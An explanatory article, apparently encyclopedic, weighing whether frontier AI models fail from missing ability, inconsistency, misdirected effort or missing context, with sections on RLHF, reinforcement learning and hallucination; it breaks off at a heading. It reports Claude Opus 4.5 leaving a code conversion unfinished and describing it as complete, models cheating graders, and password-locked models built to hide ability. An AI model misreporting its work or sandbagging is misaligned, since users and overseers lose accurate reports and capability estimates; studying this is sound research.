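# Whether frontier AI models are capable enough for their use but held back by alignment and reliability problems

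## What "capable", "reliable" and "aligned" mean, and how to tell which is missing

Frontier AI models are the most advanced general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models that can also work as agents, using software tools, reading files and carrying out tasks with many steps. In 2026 such models prove conjectures that had been open for decades and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. But people who give them ordinary office or programming work still have to check much of it. This may be because the models lack abilities the work needs. Or they may have the abilities but use them inconsistently, or use them to do something other than what the user asked for.

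In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a failure that shows how hard it is to choose between these accounts. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert some Python code to an asynchronous style, in which a program can work on one operation while another waits. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan for the changes and testing, then added asynchronous versions of most functions. But it left the program running on the old functions, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its final report, the model described keeping the old functions as an "additive approach" that preserved backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked how the code now worked, the model did not mention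 the missing parts. When he asked directly whether it had converted the code, it said it had not.

Four explanations could account for this:

- **Missing ability.** Writing an asynchronous version of one function is easy. Moving a whole program over means keeping track of which functions call which, and the model may be unable to do that.
- **Inconsistency.** The same model might complete the job on another run, and this run went wrong at some early choice, such as leaving the old functions in place.
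- **Misdirected effort.** The model may aim at work that looks finished. Greenblatt guesses that training had penalised both editing existing tests and making them fail, which would make it safest to leave the tested code alone.
- **Missing context.** The model may not have known whether other programs still depended on the old functions. A colleague who had worked on the code would know, or would ask.

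Each problem has a different remedy. A more capable model would fix a missing ability, and repeated attempts followed by a good check would fix inconsistency. Misdirected effort calls for changing how work is graded during training, and missing context calls for better information and access.

### Definitions

The most useful definitions for this problem come from an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex. Under its definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Either of two kinds of evidence is enough. One is that someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it on far less data than it first learned from, or using another technique that draws out an existing ability without adding a new one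 (known as elicitation). The other is that the model can do a second task that requires the ability to do the first.

Chen and colleagues then call a model "intent misaligned" if it produces B where the user would prefer A, is capable of producing A, and is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

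This definition only partly settles the case of the failed conversion. The model could tell a finished conversion from an unfinished one, since it answered the direct question correctly. It is less clear whether the model could have produced a finished one. Greenblatt next told it to remove the old functions and make everything asynchronous, and it again did only part of the work without mentioning the rest.

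The definition can also count a model as misaligned when it is only inconsistent. Suppose a model does what the user wants 95 times in 100 and slips at random in the other five. In those five cases it produced B, although it was capable of A and could tell which the user wanted, so it meets the definition of misaligned even though nothing in its behaviour suggests another aim. Distinguishing misdirected effort from inconsistency requires evidence that the failures lean in some direction, for instance towards whatever a grader would reward.

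The idea of intent goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. Christiano compared it to a human assistant who tries hard but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe their employer prefers them to oranges is aligned but mistaken. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned. Nobody can observe "trying" directly, and Chen and colleagues thought it unclear how far the word applies to a language model. Their conditions replace it with things an experimenter can test without deciding whether a model is conscious or has hidden plans.

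Some writers use "alignment" far more broadly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a usage it labels "Task Reliability", under which a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Every failure is then an alignment failure by definition, so the term can't be used to distinguish alignment failures from capability failures. The narrower sense, whether a model aims at what its user or developer intends, allows that distinction.

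Reliability concerns how a model uses the abilities it has. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, divides it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety (how much harm failures do).

### One success in five, or five out of five

Two metrics measure consistency. The older, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work where a program can identify a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per programming problem from a version of Codex and found at least one correct solution for 77.5% of the problems. *τ-bench* (2024), a simulation of customer service by Yao and colleagues, introduced the stricter pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The stricter measure matters in customer service because success in other runs doesn't help a customer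 whose refund goes wrong.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts overall. That figure is compatible with quite different kinds of agent:

| How the 90% comes about | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task, with independent attempts | 99.999% | 59% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 99.98% | 66% |
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% |

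The top row is 0.9 raised to the fifth power, which is 0.59. In the bottom row, each task either always succeeds or always fails, so repetition changes nothing and pass^5 stays at 0.9. With independent attempts and a 90% average, pass^5 must lie between these two values. An agent like the one in the bottom row is completely consistent, so a user who knows which tenth of the tasks it fails can rely on it for the rest.

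It follows that nobody can calculate pass^k from an overall average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, therefore runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times and works from each task's own success rate. If a task succeeds in c of n trials, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the estimate of pass^5 is 55%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) complains that researchers too often report only the average success rate, and from a single run, which cannot separate the rows of the table above.

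### Six tests

Each test below changes one thing about a failed task and compares the results. Each entry gives the result we would expect if the explanation at the top of its column fully accounted for the failure.

| Test | Missing ability | Inconsistency | Misdirected effort | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | Keeps failing | Sometimes succeeds | Keeps failing, in ways that serve the same aim | Keeps failing |
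| Ask afterwards whether it did the task | Often cannot tell | Usually spots the slip | Admits that it did not | Says yes, by its own reading of the task |
| State the requirement more explicitly | Little change | Little change | Improves, or finds another shortcut | Improves if the wording supplies the missing fact |
| Train on a few examples | Slow gains | Some gain in steadiness | Fast gains | Gains only what the examples reveal |
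| Make the work easier to check, at equal difficulty | Little change | Little change | Improves | Little change |
| Try a stronger model | Improves | May improve | May persist or grow subtler | Persists |

The best way to detect inconsistency is to repeat the same task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of the 48 tasks in the "go" tier, and all three times on 31%. That gap points to inconsistency. On the 18 tasks in the "divert" tier, the model failed every time, and three more attempts would not reveal whether it lacked an ability, a fact or the right aim.

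Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned repetition into a measurement. They drew at least 30 answers per question from models of 2025 and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when it always picks the same wrong option. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues treat errors that are mostly bias as the mark of systematic misalignment, but a model with a false belief about chemistry will also give the same wrong answer every time. Misalignment can also show up as variance, because an agent with the constant aim of making its work look finished may skip the tests in one run and quietly shrink the task in the next. Lucky successes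 can also mislead, since blind guessing on a question with four options succeeds at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

Asking the model afterwards tests whether it can recognise the failure. Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5, when asked directly, typically admitted at once that it had not followed the full instructions. But the model may infer the answer from the question. Greenblatt also found that asking the model to review something for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one. A fairer test is to ask the same question about finished and unfinished work and see whether the answers differ. Even a model that passes this test may not have used the knowledge while it worked. Rereading is a separate and easier task, and people often find unintended mistakes when they proofread their own letters.

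More explicit instructions help most where the original request left something out. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, a set of software and database tasks in which some of the needed information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and the agent can recover it by asking a simulated user. When the benchmark first appeared, models solved about 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts with complete information, and 4% to 24% without it. Since they could have closed the gap by asking, the result shows both missing context and a failure to seek it. More explicit instructions can also make a test misleading by removing part of the task. If a request lists every function to convert, the model no longer has to find them, which may be the part it could not do. In the failed conversion, the model still did only part of the work after the explicit second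 instruction, which is evidence against missing context because the requirement was clear by then.

Using a small amount of training to test for capability relies on a definition from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a study of models that keep their abilities in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. The paper defines a model as capable of a task in a given setting if developers can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulated shopper makes a vague request, and the model may ask questions before picking the intended product from 15 candidates. Reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a grader scores it highly, raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 15% to 24% and cut the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from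 53% to 19%. The model was evidently already close to being able to admit uncertainty, but it improved much less at finding the right product. Such results need careful interpretation because training can also teach something new. The evidence for a latent ability is strongest when the training uses few examples and the improvement extends to tasks unlike them.

The most direct test for misdirected effort is to vary how easy the work is to check. A grader in training can reward only what it can detect, so a model that has learned to satisfy graders should do worse on work that is harder to check. Greenblatt found most of the overselling and unfinished work on large tasks and on tasks that no program could easily grade. This fits misdirected effort, but *AI's Reliability Gap* offers another explanation. Developers can train models far more effectively on work that can be graded automatically,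 so models may be less capable at everything else. An agent that can run the check itself can also find and fix honest mistakes. The cleanest comparison would keep the task and the agent's tools the same and vary only whether the agent has reason to expect someone to inspect the result.

Switching to a stronger model should fix failures caused by missing ability, but not those caused by missing context. Chen and colleagues studied alignment to find problems that greater capability would not fix or would make worse, and they looked for one by putting buggy code in the prompt. Inconsistency does not always fall as models grow. Within the Qwen3 family, Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as inconsistent or more so, though that trend was noisy. Comparing models within one family is important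 because a newer product usually differs in its later training as well as its ability, and an improvement could come from either. Users also give stronger models harder work, which can make a shrinking problem look constant.

Greenblatt calls the failed conversion a mix of alignment and capability issues, and the tests support this. The model recognised the failure when he asked, which suggests its effort was misdirected. But it fell short again when given plain instructions, so it may also have lacked the ability. Inconsistency alone is an unlikely explanation, since he saw Opus 4.5 leave large, loosely specified tasks incomplete "pretty consistently".

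### Why the categories overlap

Following instructions, noticing one's own errors and knowing when to ask are skills that a model can be better or worse at. A model that cannot recognise that its work is incomplete will report it as complete, and a user will find that hard to tell from deceit. Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own experiment. A model may write bad code after an unusual prompt because the prompt disrupts its performance, in which case it was not capable of writing good code in that situation.

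Dai and colleagues measured how much a model's ability to do a task can differ from its ability to identify what the user wants. All 14 of their models did the shopping task about equally well when the request was complete. When requests were vague, the models differed almost threefold in how highly they ranked the intended product. On two other sets of tasks, professional work and command-line programming, the models' measured ability explained 43% and 50% of the differences in identifying what the user wanted. Much of the remaining difference was consistent across domains, as models good at identifying the user's intent in one domain tended to be good at it in others.

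A further experiment showed that the models could draw the right conclusion from good answers but were bad at asking the questions. Human volunteers, questioning the same simulated shoppers about somewhat more specific requests, found the right product 48% of the time, against 37% for the best model. When the models read the humans' conversations instead of their own, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the scores may understate what the models could do with more reasoning. Poor questioning could still be classified in any of three ways, because it is a missing skill, it leads to missing context, and it ends with the model working on the wrong task.

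Benchmarks also mix these categories. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on some safety and alignment tests rise with general capability. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot answers, had a 64% correlation with general capability even among models that had not yet been trained as assistants. One explanation the paper sets out is that if people prefer competent answers, training a model to match their preferences also makes it more competent. A rising alignment score may therefore reflect growing capability.

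Consistency is similarly tied to ability, because of simple arithmetic. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a 95% chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts (pass^5), and one that succeeds 100% of the time is fully consistent. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of raw capability. The two are separate by definition and can vary independently in the middle of the range, but they must converge near the top. The four explanations are best read as estimates of how much of a failure each remedy would remove, and these shares can overlap.

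### Capable enough for what

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, asks in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026) when further improvement stops being worth its rising cost, and answers that it depends on the task. A taco recipe, for example, doesn't require a model that can settle a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Raffel also retells the story of a powerful model that built its own framework for taking screenshots to fix a display bug, although the fix was only two lines. He suggests that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

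Whether an agent is capable enough for a use depends as much on how its work is checked as on the task. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, an agent gets it right 90% of the time, and the person catches and redoes every failure. If checking takes 10 minutes, the person spends an average of 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes per job. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average is 61 minutes, and the person would do better to work alone. If a program can check the result in almost no time, five independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 99.999%. If nobody checks, one job in ten goes out wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong one does.

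Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Saffron Huang and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of interviews that an AI conducted in December 2025 with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. People could name several worries, and for many unreliability was not the main one. In a separate count, 37% described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of those had experienced it themselves. The respondents were active users who already found Claude worth their time, so the figures do not describe the general public. The category includes invented facts, false citations and checking that takes so long it defeats the purpose, so the survey shows how common the complaint is but not what causes it.

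Views on the cause divide along the lines of the four explanations. *AI's Reliability Gap* holds that inconsistent performance is what keeps AI out of most office work and will continue to, partly because a person can learn a new task in days while retraining a model may take months. Greenblatt blames overselling and cheating mostly on training that rewards models for appearing to succeed when their work is hard to grade. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable models on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Dai and colleagues see finding out what the user wants as the growing bottleneck. Raffel suspects that models are already good enough for many uses, and would focus on making them smaller and building better systems around them.

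## What training brought out of GPT-3, Codex and later models

The idea that AI models can do more than they do by default became prominent with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained this language model only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on material from the internet. Such a model, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way, so it may follow a question with an answer, a joke or more questions.

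In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used health advice to explain why this mattered. GPT-3 had taken in a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to certain prompts suggested that it could use this knowledge. Cotra thought it might be able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it imitated them. She called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they could potentially outdo some group of people at a particular task. She wanted researchers to work on getting the full ability out of existing models without making them larger.

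Cotra was interested in tasks that have no simple measure of success, unlike Go, where wins and losses were enough to train AlphaGo Zero. For advice or summaries, the obvious measure is human judgement, which becomes less useful once the model knows more than the judges. She proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model that is better at a task than one group of people but worse than a group of experts. Without the experts' help, the first group tries to train the model to the experts' standard, perhaps by splitting up the problem or using other models as helpers.

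One serious objection was that GPT-3's medical knowledge might have been so mixed up with everything else it had read that nothing inside the model separated good advice from nonsense. In that case the model lacked the ability to judge medical advice, and someone would have had to supply that judgement. The other was that people who rate answers reward what looks good to them. Similarly, a business owner who knows no law can hire a well-meaning lawyer and still end up with a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer.

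### Codex and the buggy prompts

A few months later, OpenAI researchers measured the gap between what a model could do and what it did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they defined capability and misalignment for this purpose and applied the definitions to Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code.

The researchers took 30 programming problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, with errors such as a mistyped character or an off-by-one count. They then asked Codex to solve 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. A comment in some prompts telling it to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped a little but left most of the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples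 than with correct ones.

The gap was wider in larger models, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the problem would persist or get worse with more data and training. Codex had learned to match its training data, where bad code often comes with more bad code. A larger model is better at writing code, but also better at detecting bugs in the code so far and continuing in the same style.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" described Codex as misaligned because it wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, even though it could write better code and, the paper argued, could tell when the user wanted it. The evidence that it could tell was thin, since the paper assumed without testing that a little training would teach the model to detect the instruction. The paper also argued that the buggy examples probably did not cause much of the gap just by confusing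 the model, because public code is full of such mistakes.

The experiment is good evidence of an ability that the model did not use by default. It is weaker evidence that the model was aiming at something else, because a model that nobody has trained to follow instructions treats the added comment as just another line in the file, even though a human programmer would understand from it what the user wants.

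*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested a harder version. The researchers made 1,896 test cases by reversing one operation in a correct program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and keeping the change only if the program then failed a test. Models had to finish the program from a point after the bug, and did badly. This result is harder to interpret because the models needed additional skill to notice the bug and work around it, whereas Codex could have ignored the bugs in its examples because they belonged to other problems.

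### InstructGPT

Among the remedies that Chen and colleagues suggested was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers provide the reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
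2. **Comparisons.** For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

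The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. For each pair in which a contractor preferred response y₁ to response y₂, its training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a contractor will prefer either one. A lead of two points means 88%.

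The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Putting well-chosen examples in GPT-3's prompt narrowed the gap, but the contractors still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 71% of the time.

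Much of the improvement came from getting the model to follow instructions, as one of the paper's examples shows. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. InstructGPT's additional training data contained very little French or code, but the model could follow instructions involving both. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, with more careful prompting. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. It would be surprising if less than 2% as much computing had taught the model French or programming from scratch, so Cotra was right about at least some of what GPT-3 could do.

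### The alignment tax

The training also lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading-comprehension tests and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

Their remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during the reinforcement learning. The full objective was to maximise

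E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step gives to it, and z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data. The first term rewards answers that people would like. The β term penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding the γ term reduced the losses on all the benchmarks, and on one test of common sense the model overtook GPT-3. It still lagged on translation and on two of the reading tests. Making the β penalty stronger worked less well.

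Some of the alignment tax may come from training the model to imitate examples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared several ways of training the same base model for mathematics, then tested the resulting models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Training on worked examples reduced the model's general ability.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

A contractor can prefer an answer because it is clear, polite or on topic, even if it is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues therefore measured truthfulness separately. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required it to use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which people preferred to the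 full GPT-3 even though it was slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

Training on contractors' preferences also had side effects. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that this had led the reward model to score hedged answers higher in general. Most comparisons were also labelled by only one contractor, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

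Chen and colleagues had already warned that a more capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looked good even on careful inspection but did something else. Developers have since relied much more on rewards that a program can check. These rewards don't depend on human opinion, though models can learn to cheat the program instead.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a math problem or writes a program, software checks the final answer or runs tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Scores rose so much that many people assumed the models were learning new ways to reason.

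Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether training had only made existing abilities more dependable. If so, the original model should catch up given enough attempts at each problem. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

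To see how the curves can cross, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Training increased both the number of problems that the model almost always solved and the number that it never solved. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur during training. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem that it solves 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all eight fail. Training then has no success to reinforce, and what the model learns from other problems may make it even less likely to solve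 this one. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts in training from eight to 32, the trained model did slightly better, but the base model still overtook it.

They also tested a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, meaning that it was trained on R1's written reasoning. This model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each had, so the test can detect new ability when a model acquires it.

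Training also failed to bring out a great deal of the models' ability. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's success rate on a single attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the share of problems the base model could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

### Lucky guesses

One objection is that a model given many attempts could find the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

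Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 school-level problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On AIME problems, the base model had one for five out of six and the trained model for four out of six. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

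*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached a different conclusion by having another AI model check the reasoning and counting an answer only if the steps were sound. Many of the base model's successes failed this check, while most of the trained model's passed. But *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) planted errors in solutions and found that the AI judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. They missed errors in the steps and approved most wrong answers. The measure did separate the older base model in the original study from its trained version, but with newer models it added almost nothing to an ordinary pass@k score.

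*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) measures repeated success rather than judging the reasoning. It counts a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of attempts succeed. In the made-up example, the base model solves both problems at a threshold of 1% but neither at 50%, while the trained model solves one at either threshold. Which model counts as more capable therefore depends on how often a model must solve a problem before it is considered able to.

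### Longer training and the work of 2026

Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. Other researchers argued in 2025 that prolonged training on varied tasks does extend what a model can solve, according to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026). Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Yue and colleagues saw their model's score with 256 attempts fall steadily as training continued.

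*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added real ability, measured with 128 attempts, only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because base models have already seen so much similar material. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly suggests that an intermediate stage of training supplies missing skills, which reinforcement learning then combines and strengthens.

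The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reproduced the usual decline when reinforcement learning followed training on worked examples, but found that applying it directly to the base model raised scores with both one attempt and 32. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and its model solved every problem in the 2025 AIME that the base model or a conventionally trained model solved, plus three more. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting point.

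The evidence from agents is mixed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on one category of tool-using tasks, the trained agent did slightly worse than its base model with a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but was four points ahead with 64. The paper concludes that the agent had learned to solve problems the base model could not solve with any number of attempts, but 64 attempts are too few to establish that. In *KARL* (2026), an agent did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with 16. We would also expect this result if training had only made existing abilities more reliable, and in many of the earlier comparisons the base model needed more attempts than that to catch up.

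Most other work from 2026 finds that dependability accounts for most of the gain. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the base models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics problems with a fixed limit on answer length. Part of the improvement came from finishing within the limit, and the base models closed most of that gap when the limit was raised. On problems that both could finish, the trained models were right more often. They rarely solved a problem that the base model had failed in all eight of its tries, and the base model may have been able to solve some of those few with more tries.

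*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The researchers concluded that short training mostly teaches a model to format and organise its answers, and that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training lowered the score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%, but this result adds little because the test had only 30 problems and the difference is a single problem.

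For someone using a model, the difference between a new ability and a more dependable one can matter less than it seems. A base model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can identify that answer. On long tasks, better dependability can also look like a new ability. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step job about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time, even though it could already do every step. Most of these studies also used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they provide little evidence about how much new ability the largest training runs add.

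### Models with a hidden ability

In all these studies, nobody knew for certain what the original model could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

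A single good example could restore most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. This supports using a little training to test for hidden ability, since the ability was certainly present here and the gains came quickly.

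The method failed in several ways, and these show why slow gains don't prove that an ability is missing:

- **Poor examples.** When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that weaker model but often stayed well below its own hidden level, however many examples it received.
- **Too few successes to reward.** The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with no examples and only a score for each answer. This recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated was so bad at it that the training found few correct solutions to reinforce.
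- **The wrong kind of problem.** Training on a subject where the researchers had not hidden anything did little to unlock the subjects where they had.

The hidden abilities were probably easier to recover than naturally hidden ones would be, because the researchers had trained the models to perform well with the password. In a small experiment with models trained with the lock from the start, recovery took two to four times as much data.

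The failure with poor examples can affect real safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, which may have understated what the newer model could do. People would face the same difficulty with a model that knows more than they do, because their own demonstrations could hold it back. Reinforcement learning would work only if they could recognise correct answers they could not produce.

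## Guessing at facts instead of admitting ignorance

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI scientist, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Plausible falsehoods of this kind, usually called hallucinations, are the easiest failure to sort into the four explanations. A model that lacks information about an obscure birthday has a gap in knowledge, which a web search may fill. Giving a date anyway is a separate failure, which could be fixed without teaching the model any new facts.

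### Errors that come from predicting text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained to predict text will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The paper compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Take a set of plausible statements, some of them valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Make a test in which half the items are real training statements and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

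rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the 1/|E| threshold and the total probability those statements have in its training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Suppose the training text mentions someone but never gives their birthday. The model can do no better than assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The test then rejects the true date along with the false ones, so the model gets half the items wrong. The formula gives a false-statement rate of at least 99.7%, and a model that picks dates at random is indeed wrong 364 times in 365. By contrast, large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows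 patterns they can learn.

The paper also estimates how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. It builds on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of observations seen exactly once to gauge how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This result applies to models that match their training text. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be bad at predicting text. Rarity also doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that represent the problem poorly. DeepSeek-V3 lacked the ability to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and got it wrong in all ten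 trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly by spelling the word out in its reasoning.

*Innovation* (2026) points out another limitation in an earlier version of the theory. That version treated a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be counted as hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst decide which statements are errors.

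### What a wrong answer should cost

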